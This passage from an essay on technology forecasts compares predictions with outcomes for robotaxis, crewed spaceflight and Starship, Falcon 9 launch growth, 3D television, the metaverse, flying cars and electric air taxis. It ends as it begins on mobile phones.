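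Hubbard's Californian data are more mixed. Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in the state in September 2026, a record and 50% more than a year before. But rides for the whole quarter fell 3% from the previous quarter, partly because Waymo had stayed off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. Cars had no passenger for 47.9% of their miles, up from 41.1% a quarter earlier. Waymo may have added cars faster than it gained customers, or sent cars out to prepare new areas, but the data don't show which. Reported collisions, which include even the slightest contact, fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters available.

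Paying customers routinely use Waymo's taxis, which is most of what maturity requires. It is less certain that the taxis are affordable, because fares may not cover the cost of the rides. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. The division includes other ventures and Waymo is spending heavily on expansion, so running the taxis may account for only part of this loss.

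Tesla's self-driving taxi service is much smaller than Waymo's, but it has also progressed faster than Brooks predicted. In January he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to a real service, and that the Cybercab, its planned taxi without a steering wheel, was years away from any realistic deployment. The Cybercab began carrying passengers in Austin on September 3. Tesla now runs cars with no employee on board in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, though it still uses safety drivers around San Francisco. By October its cars had driven at most about 3.3 million miles unsupervised, a tenth of what Waymo drives in California in one quarter. The federal safety regulator is examining whether the Cybercab meets its standards. Musk was again too optimistic, since in January he expected Tesla to be in dozens of major cities by the end of 2026.

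Amazon's Zoox started charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026, after offering free trials. China also has large services. Baidu reported that its Apollo Go taxis were giving more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week by the end of October 2025, about half as many as Waymo was giving a year later.

Driverless lorries are further behind. In an old list of promised vehicles, Government Technology gave 2025 as the date for Mercedes-Benz's Future Truck. The American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in 2025 with nobody at the wheel, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the lorry manufacturer's request.

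Private cars have changed least. The "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" system that Tesla sells to owners is still level 2. In 2019 Musk planned for owners to be able to rent out their cars as robotaxis in 2020. In October 2026 Tesla said that customers would be able to do so in 2027.

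## How have forecasts of spaceflight fared?

Most forecasts that gave dates for human spaceflight have been too early, some by decades. In 1969 NASA was planning a lunar base for 1976, but nobody has stood on the Moon since 1972. Forecasters made the opposite mistake with satellites. By 2025 one type of rocket was launching more than three times a week, a rate that surprised even people who follow the industry closely.

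### Moon bases and Mars

In June 1969, a month before the first Moon landing, NASA's internal plans included a lunar base by 1976 and a space shuttle by 1977, according to a NASA history reprinted by Space Daily. The agency also wanted the country to prepare for a human mission to Mars as early as the 1980s. President Nixon had asked a committee, the Space Task Group, what should follow Apollo. Its September report, *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969), described the Moon landing as "only a beginning".

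The group proposed landing people on Mars before the end of the century and gave Nixon three options. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the Apollo missions, describes the largest as an all-out effort with a 50-man space station and a lunar base, ending with the Mars landing. NASA notes that this option required its budget to more than double by 1980. The agency was spending about $4 billion a year when the group made its proposal. Draft figures for the group showed annual spending peaking at $10 billion in the largest programme and at $6–8 billion even in the smallest.

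All the options therefore assumed that Congress would pay for another goal like Apollo, even though the main political reason for Apollo, beating the Soviet Union to the Moon, had just disappeared. There were already signs that Congress wouldn't. *The Space Shuttle Decision*, a history of how the United States came to build the Shuttle, recounts that in 1968 NASA had no approved future after Apollo. Engineers in Nevada were making rapid progress on a nuclear rocket engine that might never have a mission. On the eve of the Apollo 11 launch, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy brought demonstrators to Cape Canaveral to confront the head of NASA. Nixon turned down the Moon base and the Mars mission, and in 1972 he approved only the Shuttle.

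These dates were conditional on funding, like those in the 1976 fusion plan, so it's a little unfair to count them as failed forecasts. But even if Congress had paid, people might not have reached Mars in the 1980s. A round trip takes two years or more, and in 1969 the longest anyone had spent in space was two weeks.

### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle is a better test, because the government did build it. Its first flight, in 1981, was only about three years late, but the forecasts of what it would do once flying were much less accurate.

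| | Forecast in the early 1970s | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flights per year | 40 to 60 | 4.5 on average, 9 in the busiest year |
| Time between flights of one orbiter | About two weeks of work on the ground | At least 54 days from launch to launch |
| Cost per flight, in 2010 dollars | About $50 million | About $1.2 billion, or $1.5 billion with development |

NASA forecast a cost of $10.5 million per flight in 1971 dollars, which the table adjusts for inflation. The policy researchers Roger Pielke and Radford Byerly calculated the actual costs in 2011. Even excluding development costs, a flight cost more than 20 times the forecast.

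Much of this overrun came from the low flight rate. The cost of a flight is its share of the year's fixed costs, plus whatever that flight adds:

Cost per flight = (fixed costs per year ÷ flights per year) + extra cost of each flight

The Shuttle's fixed costs were high because NASA had to keep thousands of specialists and several large sites no matter how often it flew. In 2004, with the fleet grounded after an accident, the programme spent more than $3 billion without launching anything. Spread over five flights a year, $3 billion comes to $600 million per flight, but over 50 it comes to $60 million, which is close to the original promise. Each flight also needed a new fuel tank and refurbished boosters, so the Shuttle would have missed its cost target even at 50 flights a year, though by much less than it did.

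The Space Shuttle flew so rarely partly because technicians had to inspect its engines and thousands of heat-resistant tiles after every trip. The demand forecast was also circular, because the low price that planners expected to attract heavy traffic was only possible with heavy traffic. To reach that traffic, they assumed that the Shuttle would launch nearly every American satellite, including military ones. After the Challenger accident killed seven people in 1986, the government moved most satellites back to ordinary rockets. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Catches a Starship*, counts 133 successful returns from orbit in 30 years. The other two flights ended in the loss of Challenger and Columbia with their crews.

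### Promises by companies

When NASA retired the Shuttle in 2011, it was already paying companies to develop spacecraft to replace it for carrying crews. Some of those companies, and others, were promising trips for tourists.

| Promise | Promised date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Virgin Galactic takes paying tourists to the edge of space | 2007 | 2023 |
| SpaceX takes astronauts to orbit | 2018 | 2020 |
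| Boeing takes astronauts to orbit | 2018 | 2024, but the capsule returned without them |
| SpaceX flies two paying passengers around the Moon | Late 2018 | Customer cancelled in 2024 |
| SpaceX lands cargo on Mars | 2022 | Not launched |
| NASA lands astronauts on the Moon | 2024 | Now planned for 2028 |

SpaceX's capsule was two years late and has been reliable since. By January 2026 it had taken 11 regular crews to the International Space Station. Boeing's Starliner took two astronauts there in June 2024 for a planned stay of about a week. The capsule had problems on the way, so NASA brought it home empty, and the astronauts waited nine more months for seats on a SpaceX flight. NASA has since cut Boeing's firm order from six missions to four, the first of them without a crew.

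In 2018 Brooks predicted that two companies would have put people into orbit by 2022. He allowed more time than the official schedule did, but Boeing still missed his date.

Suborbital tourism, in which passengers go up for a few minutes and come straight down, has attracted customers, but flights have never been frequent. Brooks predicted that weekly flights would begin no earlier than 2022 and by 2026. In 2025 Virgin Galactic didn't fly while it built new vehicles, and Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin made seven flights with six people on each. At the end of that year Blue Origin was talking about weekly flights, and Brooks, who thinks the company is careful about what it promises, wrote that 2028 was starting to look plausible for them. Weeks later Blue Origin suspended its suborbital flights for at least two years to concentrate on its Moon lander.

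SpaceX never had a rocket ready for the trip around the Moon. It first offered the trip on the Falcon Heavy, then moved it to Starship and set a new date of 2023. The customer, the Japanese billionaire Yusaku Maezawa, gave up waiting in 2024.

### The return to the Moon

In March 2019 Vice President Mike Pence announced that Americans would land on the Moon by 2024. NASA had been working towards 2028 and had no lander under contract. The target later slipped to 2025, then 2026, then 2027, and is now 2028 again.

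Artemis II, the mission that went best in 2026, relied on equipment NASA had already flown. It took four people around the Moon without landing, the first time since 1972 that anyone had gone beyond low Earth orbit. NASA had delayed the planned launch to April 2026, then moved it forward to February. The mission launched on April 1 and returned safely after nine days.

Artemis III was supposed to be the Moon landing. Its lander was a version of SpaceX's Starship, which would use most of its fuel reaching orbit and have to refuel there before going on to the Moon. Estimates of the number of tanker flights needed ranged from 14 to more than 20. In January 2026 Brooks was sure that this wouldn't happen in 2027 and doubted that it ever would.

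He was right about 2027. The magazine Aerospace America (2026) reports that in late February NASA changed Artemis III to a test of meeting and docking with the commercial landers. NASA (2026) now plans to send four astronauts into low Earth orbit for the test in 2027. Officials say a mid-2027 launch is on track, but *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* (Wall, 2026) notes that they have not given a firm date.

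The crew will dock with a standard Starship, not the Moon version, and won't be able to go inside, though they will be able to enter Blue Origin's lander. The mission is therefore a much smaller step than the one it replaces, but a sensible one. Apollo also tested its lander near Earth before using it at the Moon.

The first landing is now planned for early 2028, on Artemis IV. NASA will use whichever lander does better in testing, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). Having two candidates helps, but neither has an easy schedule. Smith notes that SpaceX has still not shown that it can transfer very cold fuel between ships in orbit. Blue Origin's original contract was for a landing in 2030, so it would have to be ready two years early.

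### Starship and Mars

SpaceX's plans for Mars also depend on Starship. On September 28, 2019, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that he wanted to try to reach orbit with the rocket within six months. It first reached orbit exactly seven years later, on September 28, 2026, on its 14th flight, which Foust (2026) describes in *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*. The first 13 flights had deliberately stopped short of orbit. On the 14th, one of the upper stage's six engines shut down on the way up, and SpaceX's commentator told viewers that the ship would not go into orbit, but controllers then decided that it could. The ship released 26 Starlink internet satellites and came down after less than two orbits instead of the planned six.

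Musk's forecasts for the next few weeks or months were also unreliable. In early August he said the 14th flight would launch at the end of the month and try to return to the launch tower. It launched a month late and came down in the ocean. In September he was more careful than usual and gave the following flight a 50–60% chance of a successful catch.

On November 14, after a day in space, that ship flew back to Texas and the tower's mechanical arms caught it. SpaceX had also hoped to catch the flight's booster, but it missed its planned return and came down offshore, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). Musk expects to fly a recovered ship and booster again around the turn of the year, more likely in early 2027, and to achieve rapid reuse during 2027. The Shuttle's history suggests caution about "rapid". Recovering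 a spacecraft shows that it can survive a flight, but its cost depends on how much work it needs before it flies again.

SpaceX's president said in November 2024 that she would not be surprised by 400 Starship launches in the next four years. By mid-November 2026, almost halfway through that period, Starship had launched nine times since the start of 2025. To reach 400 by the end of 2028, SpaceX would need nearly 200 launches a year, more than Falcon 9 has ever flown in a year.

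The Mars dates have slipped even further. In 2017 Musk aimed to land cargo ships there in 2022 and to send people in 2024. Brooks added four years to the cargo date, predicting a landing no earlier than 2026. His forecast was right, but he now says he was far too optimistic and had been taken in by the hype.

Part of the delay comes from the planets' orbits. Earth and Mars line up for an efficient trip only about every 26 months, so a rocket that is a few weeks late can be delayed by two years. Starship can't use the window that is open now, in late 2026, because it can't yet refuel in orbit. The next opens around the end of 2028, which puts the earliest cargo landing in 2029, seven years after the original date.

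Brooks doubts that anyone will land on Mars before 2040 or that a settlement will start before 2050, because the published plans include neither the science needed to protect a crew on the way nor a practical design for the mission. He allows that someone may be working on both in secret.

### The rocket that beat the forecasts

While Starship ran late, SpaceX's older rocket, Falcon 9, did far better than Brooks had imagined. It had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. Brooks made no specific prediction about it, but he lists its growth among the things he missed.

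| Falcon 9 launches | 2017 | 2025 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total since the first flight | 46 | 582 | 37% |
| During the year | 18 | 165 | 32% |

Brooks calls this "a sustained growth rate of 38%", which fits if the count includes the 11 flights of the larger Falcon Heavy. The rate describes the running total of launches, which can only go up. If SpaceX had kept launching 18 rockets a year, the total would still have risen by about 19% a year, from 46 to 190. Yearly launches are a better measure of how fast the business grew, and they rose less smoothly, falling to 11 in 2019 before the real expansion began.

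Growth of 32% a year for eight years is still extraordinary for a rocket. That growth depended on reuse. Only five of the first 46 launches used a booster that had flown before, while a typical booster now flies more than 20 times. SpaceX throws away the upper stage on each flight, so Falcon 9 is nominally less reusable than the Shuttle was, but it needs far less work between flights. In 2018 Harry Jones, a NASA engineer, put the cost of launching a kilogram into low orbit at $54,500 for the Shuttle and $2,720 for Falcon 9.

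SpaceX also solved the Shuttle's problem of too little launch demand by becoming its own biggest customer. About half of Falcon 9's launches since 2018 have carried the company's own satellites, mostly for Starlink. A forecaster who counted only the satellites that other companies and governments wanted to launch would have found far too little demand for 165 flights a year. To predict that number, the forecaster would have had to foresee a new internet business as well as a cheaper rocket.

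SpaceX's forecasts for Falcon 9 have been quite accurate. It aimed for 100 Falcon launches in 2023 and made 96, then aimed for almost 150 in 2024 and made 134. The same company expected cargo on Mars in 2022, but its Falcon targets were for only one year ahead and for a rocket that already worked, so it mostly had to estimate how fast its crews could repeat a familiar job.

The growth in Falcon 9 launches may not continue, because SpaceX is replacing the rocket. In August 2026 it stopped launching Starlink satellites on Falcon 9 from Florida, though it still does so from California. A forecast that extends the trend to 2030 could be badly wrong about Falcon 9 launches even if it correctly predicts the number of satellites.

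### Why so few people go to orbit

Cheaper launches have not taken many more people into space. Eight people went to orbit in 2020, 30 in 2021, 24 in 2022, 21 in 2023, and 28 in both 2024 and 2025. The Shuttle alone carried 58 people in 1985.

The main reason is that there are few places for them to go. The International Space Station normally has seven occupants and China's Tiangong station has three, and most stay for about six months. Filling ten places twice a year takes 20 trips, which matches the number of people governments launched in both 2024 and 2025. The other eight each year were on private flights. Cheaper rockets don't make room for more people on either station, but they make more satellites worth launching, because each one adds capacity that Starlink can sell.

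Governments also pay for most of the seats, and even private flights depend on them. Axiom, which sells one trip a year to the International Space Station, fills most of its seats with astronauts from countries that can't launch their own. SpaceX has flown three other private missions that didn't visit the station, and Jared Isaacman paid for two of them. He now runs NASA, so Brooks doubts that he will buy a third.

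Safety slows human spaceflight even when funding is available. In July 2024 a Falcon 9 upper stage failed and 20 Starlink satellites were lost, but the rocket flew again 15 days later. After each of the Shuttle's two fatal accidents, NASA took more than two years to resume flights. A company can risk its own satellites on a booster that has already flown 20 times and learn from any failures, but that approach would be unacceptable with a crew on board.

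The number of people in orbit could rise if there were more space stations. The International Space Station is due to retire in 2030, and Russia, India and several private companies plan their own. Their opening dates are forecasts like those above. One company claimed in January that it would launch its station in May 2026.

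## Why did 3D television and flying cars disappoint?

3D television worked, went on sale on time and reached millions of homes, but it fell far short of expectations because most owners hardly used it. Flying cars also fell far short, because nobody has made one cheap, safe and legal enough for ordinary use, even though engineers have been building them since the 1940s. The electric air taxis now called flying cars had still not opened a regular paid service in late 2026.

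### 3D television

In early 2010, a few months after *Avatar* filled cinemas in 3D, the leading television makers began selling 3D sets for the home. Viewers wore special glasses that let each eye see a slightly different picture, which created a sense of depth.

Market researchers soon forecast how many the makers would sell. DisplaySearch, a firm that tracks the display industry, issued a forecast in July that appeared in Digital TV News' *3D TV Shipments Expected to Reach 3.4M in 2010* (2010). HDTV Magazine's *3DTV Shipment Forecasts Increase* (2010) compared it with the higher numbers of a rival, iSuppli. DisplaySearch then kept raising its forecast for 2014:

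| Forecast made | Firm | 3D sets shipped in 2010 | 3D sets shipped in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | DisplaySearch | 3.4 million | 42.9 million |
| July 2010 | iSuppli | 4.2 million | 60.5 million |
| October 2010 | DisplaySearch | 3.2 million | Over 90 million |
| January 2011 | DisplaySearch | 3.2 million | 91 million |
| Later in 2011 | DisplaySearch | (year over) | 100 million |

Early sales did not justify this growing confidence. Widescreen Review's *3D TV Not Growing As Fast As TV Makers Expected In 2010* (2010) attributed the slow start to high prices and a lack of content. DisplaySearch expected both to improve, so the same report that cut its estimate for the current year more than doubled its forecast for 2014. In January the firm called progress "slightly disappointing", according to Digital TV News' *3D TV Forecast to Reach 3.2 Million Global Shipments in 2010* (2011).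 Within months its forecast had risen to 100 million sets, according to TV Technology's *Sales of 3DTV Sets Expected to Reach 100M Worldwide by 2014*.

Part of the jump between July and October may reflect a change in what DisplaySearch counted. In July, it forecast that 42.9 million sets would make up 37% of all flat-panel televisions in 2014, which implies a market of about 116 million. In October, it forecast 90 million sets and a 41% share, which implies about 220 million.

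DisplaySearch later counted only 2.3 million 3D sets shipped in 2010, so even the estimate from January 2011, made after the year had ended, was about 40% too high. Shipments then rose to 24 million in 2011 and 41 million in 2012, almost the level that had been forecast in July 2010 for 2014. Anyone scoring that forecast by shipments in 2012 would have called it too cautious.

### Why the shipments misled

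Shipment figures for 3D televisions count sets that left the factory, whether or not buyers wanted 3D. Makers built 3D into their better televisions, which already had the fast screens it needed, so people who wanted a large, sharp picture got 3D as well. The statistics did not distinguish these buyers from 3D enthusiasts.

Viewing figures were much less encouraging. The BBC tested 3D broadcasts from 2011 to 2013, when about 1.5 million British households had a 3D television. About half of those households watched the opening ceremony of the London Olympics in 3D, but only about 5% watched the Queen's Christmas message in 3D. The BBC suspended its 3D programmes after the trial, and the American sports network ESPN closed its 3D channel, also in 2013.

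informitv's *internet enabled televisions will outshine 3dtv* (July 2010) included a forecast that 80% of televisions sold in the United States in 2014 would be 3D-ready. The market research firm NPD found that 3D sets made up 23% of American spending on televisions in 2013, 16% in 2015 and 8% in 2016. Because 3D sets cost more than average, their share of the sets sold was probably even lower. Samsung dropped 3D in 2016. LG and Sony, the last major makers to offer it, left it out of their 2017 models, and LG said that buyers did not consider it important when choosing a television.

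The same informitv report shows that the analysts could recognise a feature people would use. iSuppli expected internet-connected televisions to outsell 3D sets by a wide margin, with nearly 150 million shipped in 2014. The ranking was right, which matters more than the exact number. Makers bundled internet access with good sets, as they did with 3D, but owners went on to use it to watch streaming services every evening.

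### Glasses, discomfort, content or a small benefit?

The price of the glasses can't have been the only reason 3D television disappointed, though people usually blame the glasses. The battery-powered pairs sold with many early sets cost up to $150 each, which made it expensive to invite friends to watch a match. But from 2011, LG and others sold sets that used light, cheap glasses like those in cinemas, and 3D viewing still did not catch on.

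3D made some viewers uncomfortable. When an object seems to float in front of the screen, the eyes turn inward to aim at it while still focusing on the screen, and this mismatch can cause eye strain and headaches. But cinema audiences put up with the mismatch and the glasses. In 2010 3D films took about a fifth of North American box-office revenue, even though the tickets cost more. 3D probably did worse at home because people there talk, cook, look at their phones and walk in and out, while a cinema audience sits facing the screen for two hours.

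The lack of 3D content was obvious from the start. In TV Technology's *3-D TV shipments to reach 90 million*, Paul Gray of DisplaySearch complained of "a huge price jump and little 3-D content to watch". Broadcasters were reluctant to make 3D programmes for so few viewers, and without programmes buyers had little reason to want 3D. But 4K televisions, which have four times as many pixels as high-definition sets, also went on sale when there were almost no 4K programmes, and they became standard. They made ordinary programmes look at least as good as before, and their owners didn't have to do anything differently.

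The small benefit therefore seems to be the best explanation for why 3D television disappointed, with the other factors adding to the problem. 3D improved a few spectacular programmes but added nothing to the news, so any inconvenience was enough to put people off, however cheap the feature became. Testing this properly would require a good set that needed no glasses. Toshiba sold glasses-free sets, but they were expensive and worked only from certain positions in the room.

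### Videophones, Segways and the metaverse

AT&T had made a similar mistake about demand with its Picturephone. The company opened a commercial service in Pittsburgh in 1970, at $160 a month (more than $1,300 in today's money), and expected to have a million sets in use by 1980. Subscribers peaked at about 450 in 1973. Few people wanted to pay that much for a device that could only call the few others who had one.

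Yet video calling became routine about four decades later, on laptops and phones that people had bought for other reasons. The forecast had the date and the device wrong, but many people did want to see whoever they were talking to. 3D also came in televisions that people were buying anyway. Bundling can remove the cost of trying a feature, but it doesn't make people want it, and viewers left 3D switched off.

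The Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled electric scooter, sold badly for more ordinary reasons. It cost around $5,000, many cities banned it from pavements, and most people could walk or cycle the same distance. When its inventor Dean Kamen unveiled it in December 2001, he expected to be making 10,000 a week by the end of 2002. A safety recall in September 2006 covered every Segway sold so far, about 23,500, which was less than three weeks of the planned production. Cheap electric scooters for hire later attracted many of the customers the Segway had missed.

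Forecasters have been too optimistic about virtual worlds at least twice. In the early 1990s many expected affordable virtual-reality headsets to be common within about a decade, but according to Quartz the first products had poor screens, made people sick and largely failed. Better headsets arrived in the 2010s, but adoption still fell short of predictions. Facebook nevertheless renamed itself Meta in 2021 after the "metaverse", a set of shared virtual worlds for work and leisure. A few months later Gartner forecast that by 2026 a quarter of all people would spend at least an hour a day in it.

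A quarter of the world's population is about 2 billion people. Meta's virtual world had fewer than 200,000 monthly users in late 2022. Roblox, a gaming platform that a generous scorer could include even though it runs mostly on ordinary screens, had only about 150 million daily users in late 2025. The Meta division responsible for headsets and virtual worlds lost more than $70 billion from 2021 to 2025, so a lack of investment doesn't explain the low usage.

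### Flying cars before the air taxi

Flying cars have had the opposite problem, since plenty of people say they would like one. In 1947 the aircraft maker Convair flew a car with a detachable wing and aircraft engine on its roof, and planned to build 160,000. It built two, one of which crashed that November. Moulton Taylor's Aerocar, which could tow its folded wings behind it on the road, flew in 1949, and American authorities certified it in 1956. Taylor needed 500 orders before a manufacturer would mass-produce it. He got about half that many, and only six Aerocars were built.

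The Aerocar took the flying car past the demonstration stage more than 75 years ago. But it was a compromise that had to carry wings on the road and a car's wheels and transmission in the air. A minor collision in a car park could leave it unfit to fly, and the owner needed a pilot's licence and a runway at both ends of the trip.

Paul Moller, a Californian engineer, tried to build a flying car that needed no runway. His four-seat Skycar was supposed to take off vertically on ducted fans, cruise faster than a light aircraft and fit in a garage. In 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused his company of selling unregistered shares and misleading investors. The commission noted that about 40 years of development had produced a prototype that could hover some 15 feet above the ground. Moller settled without admitting the allegations. According to Quartz, some forecasters in the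 mid-1990s also promised flying cars by 2010.

In October 2016 Uber changed the promise of flying cars by publishing a plan for small electric aircraft that would carry passengers between landing sites in and around cities. It estimated that a trip from San Francisco to San Jose would take about 15 minutes and cost $129 at first, falling to $20 in the long run. It later scheduled demonstration flights for 2020 and a commercial service for 2023. Neither happened, and in December 2020 Uber handed the project over to Joby Aviation, a Californian aircraft developer, along with a $75 million investment.

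Brooks points out that when he made his forecasts in 2018, a "flying car" could both drive on roads and fly. The term now usually means an electric vertical take-off and landing aircraft (eVTOL) with several rotors that works as a taxi between fixed sites. The public had expected to own both flying cars and self-driving cars, but both became services, and flying cars also lost the ability to drive.

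### What an air taxi has to overcome

An aircraft hovers by pushing air downwards. With small rotors it has less air to push, so it has to push that air faster, which takes more energy. The minimum power is:

Hovering power = √(W³ ÷ (2 × ρ × A))

Here W is the aircraft's weight in newtons, ρ is the density of the air and A is the total area the rotors sweep. An aircraft of 2,400 kilograms with 40 square metres of rotor, roughly the size of the leading air taxis, needs at least 365 kilowatts to hover, or around 520 allowing for losses in the rotors and motors. If the rotors had to fit within the width of a road lane and swept only 4 square metres, the minimum would be more than three times as high, which is a good reason not to design the new aircraft as cars.

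Once the aircraft is moving forward, its wings can carry the weight, and it may need only about 200 kilowatts at 150 miles per hour. The switch from rotors to wings, called the transition, is one of the riskiest parts of the flight because the rotors have to keep supporting the aircraft until the wings can take over.

The energy has to come from a battery. A kilogram of jet fuel holds about 50 times as much energy as a kilogram of battery pack, and even after the engine has wasted most of it, the fuel does about 15 times as much useful work. Suppose the aircraft carries a 700-kilogram battery that stores 160 kilowatt-hours:

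| Use | Energy |
|---|---|
| Left in the battery to protect it (20%) | 32 kWh |
| Two minutes of hovering | 17 kWh |
| Safety reserve of 20 minutes' cruising | 67 kWh |
| Left for the trip | 44 kWh |

The remaining energy lasts 13 minutes, or about 33 miles. These are round numbers, not any company's specifications, but they show why the range is so short. If the same weight of battery held twice as much energy, the trip could be almost four times as long, because hovering and the reserve would take no more energy than before.

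Noise limits where the aircraft can fly. Their large, slow rotors are quieter than a helicopter's. NASA measured Joby's aircraft flying 500 metres away at about 45 decibels, quieter than normal conversation. Take-off and landing are louder, and people living beside a busy site would hear them every few minutes.

Regulators then have to certify the design, the factory and the operator. The type certificate, which approves the design, takes longest, because the developer has to show that the aircraft can survive failures of its motors, batteries and software. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had no ready-made rules for aircraft that take off like helicopters and cruise like aeroplanes, and finished its rules on pilots and operations only in October 2024.

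Pilots are also expensive. In a five-seat aircraft, the pilot takes one seat, and fares from the other four have to cover the pilot's wages. Removing the pilot would improve the economics but make certification harder. Private owners who flew themselves would all need training.

Finally, electric motors may make flights cheaper and quieter, but passengers still need somewhere to land near the places they want to go. A 15-minute flight saves little time if it takes 20 minutes to reach the aircraft and another 20 at the other end. More sites would help, but each needs chargers, fire protection and clear approaches. New York Airways flew helicopter passengers to a central site, the roof of the Pan Am building in Manhattan, from the 1960s until 1977, when a helicopter toppled over there and its rotor killed five people.

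### Forecasts of the air-taxi market

In 2022 Brooks came across a forecast by the research firm PitchBook that air taxis would take in $1.5 billion worldwide in 2025. At $100 a seat, that would have meant about 41,000 passengers a day. The forecast bewildered him because he could not find a single video of people taking this kind of flight. By his account, actual revenue from flights in 2025 was zero.

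PitchBook's forecast came with the news that Volocopter, a German developer, was raising $352 million. Volocopter had planned to carry passengers at the 2024 Paris Olympics, but its aircraft wasn't certified in time and made only test flights. The company filed for insolvency that December and came out of it in 2025 with a new owner. Lilium, another German company, had about 800 employees in 2022. It became insolvent twice within a few months, the second time in February 2025, after staff had worked for some time without pay.

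These failures show the financial risk of late certification. An eVTOL company has to pay hundreds of engineers for years before it can sell its first ticket, so a delay of two or three years can use up all its money even if the aircraft flies well. The failures don't prove that air taxis are impossible, just as the bankruptcies of early carmakers didn't prove that cars were.

### Joby, Archer and EHang in late 2026

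The two leading American companies, Joby and Archer, planned to start commercial flights in 2025. According to AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026), both now aim for 2027.

Joby's latest delay emerged within a few months. In July 2026, Aviation Week ran the headline *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year’s End*. In August, the company still aimed to carry its first passengers before the end of 2026, according to *Joby Sets September Start for Texas eIPP Flights* (Ryan, 2026). By November 4, its finance chief put the first commercial operations in 2027, although the company's quarterly filing still gave a target of 2026.

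Joby's aircraft has made progress. It completed a transition between vertical and forward flight with a pilot on board in April 2025, flew between two places in Dubai that November, and has since been demonstrated in Texas and Florida under a federal pilot programme. Joby can sell seats under that programme only after FAA pilots have done a substantial amount of certification flying. Those pilots will begin training on the aircraft in the first half of 2027. AIN reports that the test flights that follow typically take six to 18 months, though Joby hopes to shorten this by using several aircraft at once. If the tests began in mid-2027 and took the usual time, they would end between late 2027 and the end of 2028. Joby has given no date for its type certificate.

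Archer is further behind. Its Midnight aircraft has not made a transition with a pilot on board, although the company expects one by the end of 2026. Archer cancelled three public demonstrations in 2025, according to Brooks. In November 2026 the FAA gave it a certificate to show the aircraft to potential customers, but only with runway take-offs and landings. Midnight must fly another 50 hours after the transition before Archer can apply to show them vertical take-offs and landings.

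*Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Archer's chief executive plans to be the company's first passenger in 2027. Archer also wants to fly at the Los Angeles Olympics in 2028. Flights under its current kind of certificate would be demonstrations. Joby and Archer both need full type certification before they can run a routine service.

EHang, a Chinese company, already has the certificates that Joby and Archer lack. Chinese regulators have approved the design and production of its pilotless two-seat EH216-S, as well as the individual aircraft and the operator. *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026) reports that the EH216-S had made more than 5,000 passenger flights in Hefei by September 2026, but describes commercial operations there as still in the future.

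In March 2026 EHang said it would start selling tickets that month. It didn't, and in August it withdrew its 600 million yuan revenue forecast for the year after earning only 17% of that in the first half, as Caixin's *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明 亿航撤回6亿元年营收指引* (2026) reports. The company blamed the delay on a late-June accident involving a piloted light sport aircraft, which had no direct connection to EHang but made regulators more cautious about all low-altitude flying. *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (吴, 2026) reports that in mid-July the Hefei site was still in trial operation, without permission to sell tickets to the public. EHang's chief executive now calls certification only an "admission ticket" to running a service.

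The accident can't explain why EHang had not started service in March, April or May. The company's experience is a reason for caution about forecasts for Joby and Archer, many of which assume that service will start soon after the type certificate is issued.

### Brooks's forecasts

Brooks has been among the harshest critics of these companies. In January 2026 he judged that Joby was years away from a real taxi service and many more years from a profitable one. He compared its plan for Dubai, with three announced landing sites, to a railway with three stations. The delays since then support him on the timing. But he is wrong that air taxis are not happening "even at a tiny scale", because EHang has flown thousands of passenger flights, even if they don't amount to a business.

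His dated forecasts concern vehicles that people can own. Besides predicting that no American would be able to buy a flying car before 2036, he wrote in 2018 that flying cars would not reach 0.01% of American cars before 2042, or 0.1% before 2050. The lower threshold is about 26,000 vehicles, more than twice the number of civil helicopters in the United States.

Whether Brooks's forecast for 2036 holds depends on what counts as buying a flying car. Read literally, it was already wrong when he made it, because a few people, including the actor Bob Cummings, bought Aerocars in the 1950s. Brooks presumably meant a new model on general sale, and a single expensive model before then would be enough to prove him wrong.

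The nearest candidate he discusses is the Pivotal Helix, a one-seat electric aircraft priced at $190,000, which had taken orders but made no deliveries when he wrote. A Wall Street Journal reporter who tried it was so airsick that he failed his first flight test after three days of training. He needed another four days, and medication, to qualify. Even then, he could fly only over water or private farmland. The Helix also can't drive on a road.

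## Which technologies arrived sooner than forecast?

Mobile phones, solar power and recent AI spread or improved much faster than most specialists had forecast. People pay less attention to these errors than to those about fusion or flying cars, partly because they soon stop discussing forecasts about a technology once it has arrived.

### Why failures are easier to remember

Suppose that in 1980 forecasters predicted that 100 new technologies would arrive in 2010. Half arrived in 1990 and the other half will arrive in 2030, so the forecasters were too pessimistic as often as they were too optimistic. Someone who looks in 2026 for technologies that have been promised for decades will find only the 50 that are late. The 50 that came early are now ordinary products, and hardly anyone remembers that experts expected them to take longer.

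Lists of famous disappointments and pleasant surprises cannot show whether forecasters are more often too optimistic or too pessimistic, because each list includes only one kind of error. Solar panels, for example, are on the list of surprises only because forecasters underestimated them. A list of disappointments likewise makes forecasters look more overoptimistic than they are.

To find out which technologies arrived sooner than forecast, a researcher has to choose the cases before looking at the results. The programmer Dan Luu did this when he assessed futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones, and found that all of them had poor records. Luu then picked some better forecasters from memory for comparison, and warned that this could introduce biases. In forecasting tournaments on technology, the organisers likewise set the questions before anyone knows the answers.

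### Mobile phones

The most famous underestimate concerns mobile phones. In the usual account, repeated in WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T in 1980 that the United States would have 900,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000. The actual number was 109 million, about 120 times as many.

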